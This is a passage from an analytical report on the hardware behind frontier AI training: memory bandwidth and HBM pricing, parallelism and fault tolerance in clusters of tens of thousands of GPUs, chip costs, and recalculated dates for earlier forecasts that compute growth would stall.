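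The utilisation figures suggest that these methods have worked. Beam's B300s delivered about 19 times as much throughput per chip as the V100s that trained GPT-3, with only about nine times the bandwidth. If memory had been the main limit in both runs, and the software had moved as much data per operation, the gain would have been closer to nine times. Two runs of different models are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that memory bandwidth stopped training throughput from growing.

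### Why generating text is more exposed

A finished model reads a prompt all at once, much as in training, but it writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to read the weights again for every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 16 bits, answering one user on an H100, the roofline rule gives:

- Reading the weights: 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 4.8 ms per token
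- Arithmetic at peak speed: 16 × 10⁹ FLOP ÷ 989 TFLOP/s = 0.016 ms per token
- Highest possible speed: about 210 tokens per second, at 0.3% of peak throughput

Gholami and colleagues measured the effect by running two models with similar designs on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text token by token. Both needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

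More bandwidth does not always bring a proportional gain in speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, serving one user at a time. The L4, a small GPU with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of its peak, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 had 11 times the bandwidth but moved data less than four times as fast. At 27% of peak bandwidth, the H100's limit of 210 tokens per second drops to about 56.

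Companies can serve many users at once, so that each read of the weights produces one token per user. But the model also stores data about each user's text, called the key-value cache, and has to read all of it for every new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in that study, the cache for a text of 16,384 tokens is about 2.1 GB. About 30 such users would fill an H100's 80 GB. That limits the batch to a tenth of the roughly 300 tokens needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so memory capacity limits speed as well as model size.

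Demand is moving towards work limited by how fast memory can supply data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, and predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from faster arithmetic. Labs also now train models partly by having them generate answers and rewarding the good ones, and that part of training is limited by memory in the same way as serving users.

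### Supply and price

HBM was becoming more expensive even before the shortage of 2026. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Their source is a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the 2025 prices must have been forecasts. Over roughly the same period, the price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory nearly halved.

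The price of ordinary memory also surged in 2026, which gave manufacturers less reason to make HBM. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes reports that SK Hynix, a leading HBM supplier, was slowing its move to HBM4 and shifting capacity to ordinary memory. In *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, Li (2026) saw this as leverage for raising HBM4 prices. By July, industry sources cited in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) said HBM prices could more than double the following year.

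The contract prices reported since then fit that forecast. 凤凰网's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) says that Samsung asked for $32 per gigabyte ($4 per gigabit) for HBM4 in 2027, compared with about $12 per gigabyte for the previous generation. It also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the average price of HBM will rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are switching to the more expensive HBM4. 박's *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at an August trade show that SK Hynix would charge NVIDIA $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40. These figures are second-hand, but SK Hynix has since confirmed that it settled its 2027 volumes and prices. 박's *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (2026) adds that the company's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter.

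The effect on the cost of an accelerator depends on how much of the increase its maker passes on. Rubin has 288 GB of memory:

- At $12 per gigabyte: about $3,500
- At $32 per gigabyte: about $9,200
- Difference: about $5,800

Suppose the accelerator would otherwise sell for $50,000. If NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by 12%. If it instead charged four times the cost of its parts, for a 75% gross margin, the price would rise by 46%. In a forecast where training costs grow 3.1-fold a year, training would reach a spending limit about one month sooner with the smaller increase and about four months sooner with the larger one.

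HBM shortages can also limit how many accelerators a company can build. NVIDIA had shown Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, with 1 TB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes reports that the company was testing versions with as little as 192 GB because it feared it could not get enough HBM. Cantor's contacts gave the same reason for NVIDIA's interest in stacks of eight memory dies instead of 12. The same number of dies then fills 1.5 times as many stacks, which helps NVIDIA meet its plan to ship about 15 million GPUs. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to begin volume shipments of the shorter stacks in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

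A chip with less memory can have the same peak throughput, so this trade maintains the total supply of FLOP/s. But labs have to spread each model over more chips.

### Whether the stall forecasts considered memory

The stall forecasts mostly left memory out of their calculations, although it was a well-known problem. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) listed it among three challenges for AI chips and reported that processors had improved 60% a year since the 1980s, compared with 7% for memory.

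Lohn and Musser came closest to including the supply of data to the chip. Their undated argument about splitting models across processors is partly about memory capacity. Their chip-supply calculation also indirectly included time spent waiting for data, because it used a measured speed for the A100, about half its peak. Cotra's assumed utilisation of a third, later a half, covered such delays indirectly too.

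Omitting memory bandwidth is harder to excuse in the forecasts based on the physics of chips. Neither Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model nor Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's had a term for it, so neither would show the slowdown in a chip that had plenty of arithmetic circuits but received data too slowly to keep them busy. Hennessy and Patterson did discuss memory, but as a reason for optimism, since a specialised chip's memory reads can be planned in advance.

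Accounting for the memory wall would hardly have changed the forecast dates. Gholami and colleagues put the growth of memory bandwidth at 1.6-fold every two years, or a doubling every 2.9 years. If computation per dollar had grown only that fast, Lohn and Musser's projected cost would still have crossed GDP between November 2026 and May 2027, because that rate lies between the two- and four-year doubling times they tried. In the reconstruction of Heim's forecast, using this rate lowers annual growth in computation per dollar from 1.3-fold to 1.26-fold and brings the crossing forward by about three months.

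## Clusters from thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips

No single accelerator has enough memory or speed to train a large language model, so labs divide the work among thousands. The number of chips a lab can use at once depends on how much data they must exchange and how often they fail.

### One model on 16,384 chips

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its training in detail. The model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, and each layer passes on a list of 16,384 numbers for every token. In a typical setup, training it takes this much memory:

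- Working copy of the weights, in 16 bits: 2 bytes per parameter
- Gradients and master weights, in 32 bits: 4 + 4 bytes
- Two running averages of past gradients, which help set the size of each update: 4 + 4 bytes
- Total: 18 bytes × 405 billion = 7.3 TB, which would fill 91 H100s

Even with unlimited memory, one H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train Llama 3 405B at the speed per chip that Meta measured. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and combined several ways of dividing the work among them.

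Data parallelism trains copies of the model on different parts of the text. Meta ran 128 copies, each spread over 128 GPUs, and gave each copy 131,072 tokens per training step. The copies calculate different gradients and have to add them up before updating the weights, an operation called an all-reduce. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a study for Epoch AI, shows that each participant must receive almost two numbers for every number in the sum.

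Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several GPUs, in Meta's case the eight in one server. For a token represented by (1, 0, 2, 3) and weights (2, 5, 1, −1), one GPU can calculate 1 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2 while another calculates 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −1. The GPUs then have to exchange and add these results to get the output, 1. A transformer layer usually needs four such exchanges per step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

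Pipeline parallelism gives each server a different group of layers. Meta divided Llama 3 into 16 stages of about eight layers each, so the 16,384 numbers that represent a token move to another server only after about every eight layers.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has several alternative blocks of weights and a router picks one or more for each token. Llama 3 405B has no experts, but if it did, Meta could have put them on different GPUs and sent each token to the GPU holding its expert. Tokens would then move between GPUs at every layer instead of every eighth layer, and GPUs with rarely chosen experts would sit idle.

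### Why some connections have to be faster

One training step covers 128 × 131,072 = 16.8 million tokens and takes about 6.2 seconds at Meta's measured speed. Each GPU's network connection carries 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second. The traffic figures in the table are estimates based on Meta's layout, and the last row is for a hypothetical version of the model with one expert per token.

| Method | What the GPUs exchange | Data received per GPU per step | Time at 50 GB/s |
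|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 GPUs | Partial sums within each layer | 237 GB | 4.7 s |
| Data, 128 copies | Gradients and updated weights | 19 GB | 0.4 s |
| Pipeline, 16 stages | Outputs of every eighth layer | 1 GB | 0.02 s |
| Expert (hypothetical) | Outputs of every layer | 8 GB | 0.2 s |

Communication for tensor parallelism would take up most of the training step on the ordinary network, and the next calculation usually can't start until the chips' partial results have been added together. Labs therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where NVIDIA's NVLink connections carry about 450 GB/s in each direction and cut the communication time to half a second.

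Meta placed the 128 copies of the model furthest apart in its network, although data parallelism moves more data than pipeline parallelism. Delays between the copies do little harm because a GPU can fetch weights in advance and send gradients while it is still calculating. For texts of 131,072 tokens, Meta also used context parallelism, which divided each text among 16 groups of GPUs.

The main cost of a pipeline is idle time. If all the text went through the 16 stages together, only one stage would work at a time and the GPUs would be idle 94% of the time. Labs cut the batch into m slices so that several stages can work at once:

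idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + m)

With 16 slices, the idle share is still 15 ÷ 31 = 48%. Engineers reduce it further by giving each server several separate layers instead of one block, so that each slice passes through the pipeline several times. With eight separate layers per server, the idle share falls to 15 ÷ (15 + 8 × 16) = 10%. Pipeline traffic grows about eightfold, but from a low starting level.

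### Chips installed and chips in one run

In 2020, Microsoft announced a system for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs and 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per server. Llama 3's servers had eight times that bandwidth, and an H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100, so network bandwidth had grown about as much as chip speed.

The number of chips at a site is only an upper limit on the number in a training run. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,576 GPUs, but the run used at most two-thirds of them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that on two older Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total, jobs with 4,000 or more GPUs took up only 12% of the GPU resources. The largest runs have grown a great deal since. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes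 Meta's own work at the scale in its title and puts other runs after Llama 3 at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs.

Most figures for the newest sites are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. It reports capacity in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the peak performance of one H100.

| Date | System | Installed | Used in one run | Source of the figures |
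|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Microsoft's system for OpenAI | 10,000 GPUs | Perhaps all, for GPT-3 | Microsoft; NVIDIA for the run |
| 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 cluster | 24,576 H100s | 16,384 | Meta |
| September 2024 | xAI's Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | – | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 280,000 H100-equivalents | – | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | xAI's Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | – | Epoch AI |

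In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (1,019,000 H100-equivalents), the Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (769,000). Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a site may run many jobs at once, and that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site's owner may also not be its user, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1.

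Elon Musk's own counts mostly agree with these estimates. According to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), he put Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100s and 30,000 GB200s. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so that is about 275,000 H100-equivalents. In September 2026 he said that Colossus 2 was running 550,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and that two more batches of 220,000 would start by the end of November. If both batches had started on time and none of their chips were among the 550,000, Colossus 2 would have had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is far below that, so the new chips were probably late or Musk had already counted some of them.

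Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 has about 58 times as many chips as Microsoft's 2020 system, and each chip is about 20 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

A 100-day training run using all of xAI's Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4 took. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if the trend held. A year later, no single site had that many.

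### Llama 3's utilisation and interruptions

When Meta trained Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs, each GPU delivered 430 TFLOP/s, or 43% of its 16-bit peak. With 16,384 GPUs, each delivered 400 TFLOP/s, or 41%, so doubling the number of GPUs made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta had kept the total batch size the same, so each copy of the model processed half as much text per step. Training on long texts lowered the percentage of peak to 38%.

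GPT-3's utilisation had been just under 20%. Meta achieved about twice that on a larger cluster, probably through careful tuning, since Beam's utilisation was only 21% even on newer chips.

These figures exclude the time when training stopped. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47, for instance to update firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. A single broken GPU could stop the whole run because every step needs results from all the GPUs. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

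The table compares the causes with those in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which Salpekar and colleagues describe.

| Cause | Llama 3, number | Llama 3, share | Later job, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% | 7% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% | 23% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% | 7% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% | 5% |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 8% | 6% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1% | 5% |
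| PCIe devices | – | – | 18% |

Meta's Llama 3 paper attributes 30.1% of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The same mistake affects its total for all GPU problems, including memory, which should be 64% instead of 58.7%. In the later job, Meta had fixed many of the GPU faults, and memory had become the most common cause of interruptions.

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's later job, corrupted data or invalid numbers from seven servers caused 37 interruptions, some of which took days to investigate. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to more than ten million.

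### Failure rates and checkpoints

If GPUs fail independently, the time between failures is inversely proportional to their number. Llama 3's record gives:

- Time between unexpected interruptions: 54 days ÷ 419 = 3.1 hours
- Time between interruptions per GPU: 3.1 hours × 16,384 = 5.8 years
- Expected time on 100,000 GPUs: 5.8 years ÷ 100,000 = 30 minutes

A GPU that causes one interruption in almost six years is fairly reliable, but a cluster of 100,000 such GPUs would still stop about 47 times a day.

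Labs limit the damage by regularly saving the state of the training run as a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the faulty server, load the latest checkpoint, and repeat the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time. If a lab saves every 10 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, each failure wastes an average of 15 minutes: 10 to restart and 5 to repeat lost work. Failures every 3.1 hours would then waste 8% of the time, which fits Meta's figure of more than 90% useful time. Failures every 30 minutes would waste half the time.

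Meta's experience at 100,000 GPUs was worse than this. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, fewer than Llama 3's, and spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes. Restarts also became slower. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a complete restart took up to 10 minutes.

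A 10-minute stop in every 18 minutes reduces useful time to 44%, before counting repeated work. With checkpoints every five minutes, each failure would also mean repeating an average of 2.5 minutes of work, which would reduce useful time to about 31%.

Meta's solution stops only the copy of the model that contains the broken GPU. The other copies keep training with somewhat less text per step. When the repaired copy returns, it loads the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero to its first step, so all copies end the step with the same weights. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this shortened the stop from 10 minutes to three and raised useful time from 44% to 80%. Meta checked the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

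Larger clusters may need more redundancy. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving several groups of GPUs the same data, so that a step can finish even if some of them fail. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this method trained models in 40–50% less time than ordinary replication, but it still needed two to three times as much computation as training without redundancy. If a lab needed that much extra computation, much of a larger cluster's added capacity would go to protecting it from failures.

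### Batch size, bandwidth and latency

Even if hardware never failed, the need to move data between chips would limit the size of training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run, data movement starts to lower utilisation substantially above about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4's compute. They put the absolute limit at about 10³¹ FLOP.

The easiest way to use more chips is to add copies of the model and give each the same amount of text as before, which makes the batch larger. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but only up to a point:

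improvement per step = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

At a batch size equal to the noise scale, a training step achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice the compute yields only a third more progress. Better models can use larger batches because their remaining errors are harder to detect. In the study's main case, the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so 100 times the compute allows a batch only 2.2 times as large. Another estimate, closer to the cube root, would allow a batch 4.6 times as large.

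If the batch can't grow fast enough, each GPU has to work on a smaller piece of each matrix product. Halving the width and height of the matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the GPU needs twice as much data per multiplication, and eventually the network can't keep up.

Faster chips can lower the limit on efficient training runs if network bandwidth doesn't keep up. By the study's formula, the largest efficient run is about 10²⁷ FLOP on V100 servers, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100 servers and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100 servers. The limit is lower for H100 servers than for A100 servers because they have 3.2 times the arithmetic speed but only twice the network bandwidth. The H100 figure matches the limit in Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

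More bandwidth would not remove the last limit, latency, which is the minimum delay before a result arrives. Each layer has to wait for the layer before it, and each step has to wait for the previous update. The study assumes a delay of 9 microseconds for each matrix product, a model with 100 layers, and a batch of 4 million tokens:

- Shortest possible step: 4 matrix products per layer × 100 layers × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds
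- Steps in 90 days: 2.2 billion
- Tokens: 2.2 billion × 4 million = 8.6 × 10¹⁵
- Parameters, at 20 tokens each: 4.3 × 10¹⁴
- Training compute: 6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ = 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Both limits are very sensitive to the assumptions because they depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Meta had already started training Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the size twice during training, to 16.8 million. With that final batch size and Llama 3's 126 layers, both limits are 11 times higher, and the efficient limit for H100 servers rises to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

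Faster connections between servers would also help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the best connections available in 2024 would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks now connect 72 GPUs through NVLink, up from eight. Data movement will probably not stop growth at 10²⁸ FLOP, but it will make large clusters depend more on expensive networks.

### Training across buildings and campuses

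Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster was too large for one building. Salpekar and colleagues describe a single network that joins several nearby buildings. Delays between racks are seven times as long as those between two GPUs in the same rack, delays between zones of a building are 15 times as long, and delays between buildings are 30 times as long. The connections between buildings also have less capacity than those within a zone. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings.

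In principle, the same approach works over much longer distances. Suppose Meta had divided the copies of Llama 3 between two sites 1,000 km apart:

- Gradients each site must receive per step: 405 billion × 4 bytes = 1.6 TB
- Bandwidth needed in each direction: 1.6 TB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 260 GB/s
- Delay in the fibre: about 5 milliseconds, or less than 0.1% of a step

If each site first added up its own gradients, the two sites would need only as much bandwidth between them in each direction as five of the cluster's GPUs have. Using tensor parallelism to split each layer between the sites would be far too slow, because the model's 126 layers need 504 exchanges, and the delay alone would add 2.5 seconds for every slice of the batch.

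Spreading a training run over several sites also lets a company draw on more than one local power supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of US sites could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if the connections between them had enough bandwidth.

Google seems well placed to train one model across several campuses. In *Data Centers 2026*, datacenterrichness calls training across buildings and campuses a growing focus of the industry and points to Google's groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI lists the sites separately, but its mid-2026 estimates for three in the Omaha area (Omaha, Papillion and eastern Council Bluffs) add up to about 380,000 H100-equivalents. A ranking of single sites may therefore understate how much compute Google can use for one training run. But these campuses also do ordinary cloud work,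 and their size does not prove that Google has trained one model on all of them. The detailed public evidence from Meta covers only nearby buildings.

### Engineering and purchases

Lohn and Musser reported doubts in 2022 that developers could spread transformers over many more processors. Engineers found ways to do so, but most of the growth in clusters since 2022 has come from buying more and faster chips.

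Llama 3's cluster delivered about 27 times as many operations per second as 10,000 V100s did at GPT-3's measured speed. Faster chips contributed a factor of 7.9, higher utilisation 2.0 and a larger number of chips 1.6. Meta's engineers achieved much of the gain in utilisation, but utilisation was already 41% and can rise at most another 2.4-fold, to 100%. The number of chips has no such limit and later grew much faster.

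Without better engineering, though, many of those purchases would have been wasted. Meta's figures for useful time show how much:

| Cluster | Useful time | Equivalent number of GPUs that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 GPUs, full restarts | 96% | 31,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs, full restarts | 44% | 44,000 |
| 100,000 GPUs, restarting one copy | 80% | 80,000 |

Tripling the number of GPUs made training 2.6 times as fast with the new method, whereas it would have been only 1.4 times as fast with the old one.

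Buying and installing the chips is also hard. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers once rented small amounts of compute, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of GPUs, and now need to build new data centres. The GPU shortage of 2023 delayed some of these purchases. Jin (2026), in *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*, reports that Colossus 2 can add GPUs in batches of 110,000 and that its main constraint is optical links and network equipment. Musk has called it extremely difficult to bring so much compute online quickly.

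In a forecast based on cost, a larger cluster does not by itself delay the spending limit, because every extra chip adds to the bill. Better engineering does, because it gets more training out of the same chips. Raising useful time from 44% to 80% provides 1.8 times as much compute per dollar. If training costs grow 3.1-fold a year, that delays the limit by about six months.

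## The forecasts recalculated with actual hardware and actual spending

To judge the stall forecasts, we need to know how much of the growth in training compute came from better hardware and how much came from higher spending.

### What made training runs larger

The hardware equation multiplies the number of chips, their peak throughput, their utilisation and the duration of the run. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the four contributions add up to 100%:

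share of one factor = log (growth of that factor) ÷ log (growth of compute)

Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 121 times as much as GPT-3. Its H100s had 7.9 times the peak throughput of GPT-3's V100s, so faster chips contributed 43% of the growth on a log scale (log 7.9 ÷ log 121).

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is closer to the frontier. Epoch AI ranked it as the largest known run in mid-2026, but the details of its hardware are less certain. If xAI used 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, as assumed in the table, the run would have taken 146 days. xAI's Colossus 1 site had that capacity in September 2024.

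| Factor | GPT-3 to Llama 3 405B | Share of growth | GPT-3 to Grok 4 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 7.9× | 43% | 7.9× | 28% |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 10% | 10× | 31% |
| Duration | 4.5× | 32% | 9.9× | 31% |
| Utilisation | 2.05× | 15% | 2.0× | 10% |
| Training compute | 121× | 100% | About 1,600× | 100% |

The split between chip count and training time is the least reliable part of the table. It assumes that GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, but OpenAI may have used 1,000 for 148 days. In that case, Grok 4's run lasted no longer than GPT-3's, and the increase in chip count alone accounts for 62% of the growth. The increase in total chip-hours is more reliable because GPT-3's total is the same in both cases. Grok 4 used about 99 times as many chip-hours, which accounts for 62% of the growth.

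Grok 4's utilisation is also a guess. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the lab rewards the good ones. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that this stage has much lower utilisation than ordinary training. If Grok 4 averaged 20% utilisation, the share of chip-hours rises to 72%.

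Epoch AI has published a similar breakdown for models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. Throughput per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold, so they contributed about 27%, 40% and 33% of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year and would have contributed 7%. Using only the five largest models at a time raises the contribution from the number of chips to 48%.

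The breakdown also depends on the starting year. If it starts in 2017, throughput per chip grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, probably because the longer period includes more of the jump to matrix circuits.

Growth in the number of chips looks slower if we compare only record training runs with published chip counts. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3, trained on 16,384 in 2024. The number of chips grew 1.46-fold a year between those two runs, though Google trained Gemini Ultra on a larger, undisclosed number.

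### What the chips cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists sale prices for four NVIDIA chips. The throughput figures below are for 16-bit arithmetic, except for the K80, which has only a 32-bit rating.

| Chip | Year of price | Price | Peak throughput | Throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | $5,000 | 8 TFLOP/s | 1.6 GFLOP/s |
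| P100 | 2016 | $5,699 | 19 TFLOP/s | 3.3 GFLOP/s |
| V100 | 2018 | $11,458 | 125 TFLOP/s | 10.9 GFLOP/s |
| A100 | 2020 | $15,000 | 312 TFLOP/s | 20.8 GFLOP/s |

From the P100 to the V100, throughput rose 6.6-fold and the price doubled, so throughput per dollar rose 3.3-fold. From the V100 to the A100, throughput rose 2.5-fold and the price 1.3-fold, so throughput per dollar rose 1.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher prices offset 37% of the first throughput gain and 29% of the second.

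More recent chips fit the same pattern. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, and has 106 times the throughput. On a log scale, the higher price offset 37% of the gain, and buyers kept the rest. Some of the extra money paid for more silicon and memory rather than adding to NVIDIA's profits.

Much of the improvement in price-performance came before the forecasts. A GB300 delivers about 19 times as much throughput per dollar as a P100, but the V100 already delivered about three times as much. That leaves a sixfold gain over the next seven years, or 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates a faster rate of 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The recalculations below use both rates.

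These prices are for bare chips. Cottier and colleagues multiply them by 1.5 to 1.7 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.23 for the network between servers. An A100 in a working cluster cost about $30,600. The multipliers changed little from one generation to the next, so they affect the level of costs more than the growth rate. The A100's price-performance also improved by a fifth as the chip aged, because its price had fallen to $12,500 by 2022.

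Rental prices suggest a larger gain. Lohn and Musser quoted $2.48 an hour for a V100. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, which has the same 16-bit peak as the H100. An hour on the H800 costs about as much as an hour on the V100 did and provides 7.9 times the throughput, so a dollar buys 6.5 to 13 times as much computation. This probably overstates the gain, because the V100 price is a public list price, and Cottier and his co-authors found that cloud companies often quote large customers much less.

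### Purchase, rental and depreciation

GPT-3 took 3.55 million V100-hours at its measured speed. The cost of those hours varies more than a hundredfold with the price basis:

- Buying 10,000 V100s with servers and networking: 10,000 × $23,800 = $238 million
- Renting them at $2.48 an hour: 3.55 million × $2.48 = $8.8 million
- Value the chips lost during the run: about $1.8 million

The last figure uses the method of Cottier and colleagues, who assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. If GPT-3's chips were 1.7 years old, each was worth $13,800 when training began. The run used 405 chip-years, and in their linear approximation each chip-year cost about 32% of that value. They call the total the amortised cost, and they also add electricity.

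Of the three figures, only the purchase price depends on how many chips OpenAI used at once. It drops to $24 million if the company used 1,000 V100s for 148 days.

For GPT-4, Cottier and his co-authors estimate $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million in amortised hardware and electricity. Their rental estimates were about twice their amortised ones on average. They could check their estimates against reported costs for only two models. For BLOOM, an open language model, the true cost of the final run was probably about $1.2 million, between their estimates of $0.8 million and $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the reported cost of $1.98 million was above both their amortised estimate of $0.7 million and their rental estimate of $1.5 million. Cottier and his co-authors consider their amortised estimates for GPU-trained models accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

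The three cost measures agree much better on growth rates than on levels. Since 2016, the amortised cost of frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year, and the rental and purchase costs have each grown 2.5-fold. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, higher spending accounted for 61% of the growth on the amortised basis, almost exactly the share that chip-hours accounted for in the comparison of GPT-3 and Grok 4. Excluding Google's TPUs, whose prices Cottier and his co-authors had to estimate, amortised costs grew about threefold a year and spending accounted for 77%.

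In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the cost of the most expensive known training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That implies an amortised cost of about $400 million. An estimate for Grok 4 is similar. Training it would have taken 351 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $530 million to $1.05 billion at rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Halving this to convert from rental to amortised cost gives $260 million to $530 million.

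### The recalculated dates

The table changes the forecasters' inputs one or two at a time. "Actual hardware" means computation per dollar growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.49 a year. The two spending columns keep the original hardware assumptions and replace the spending ceiling with an amount companies have actually spent.

The first spending ceiling is $400 million, the cost of the record training run. Lohn and Musser's row uses $800 million because they worked in rental prices. The second ceiling is a whole company's compute budget. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion.

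The last column uses actual hardware and the original ceilings, but with compute growing 4.2-fold a year. That is Epoch AI's estimate for the period after 2018 and the average rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

| Forecast | Original inputs | Actual hardware | Record run as ceiling | Anthropic's budget as ceiling | Actual hardware, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, $20 billion | January to September 2022 | February to May 2022 | March to July 2020 | April 2022 to February 2023 | January to November 2025 |
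| Carey, $200 billion | January 2023 to January 2024 | March to July 2023 | As above | As above | December 2026 to January 2028 |
| Lohn and Musser, US GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 | January to May 2027 | March 2022 | October 2023 to February 2024 | Mid-2031 to autumn 2032 |

Carey's original dates include the correction to his arithmetic.

### Better hardware

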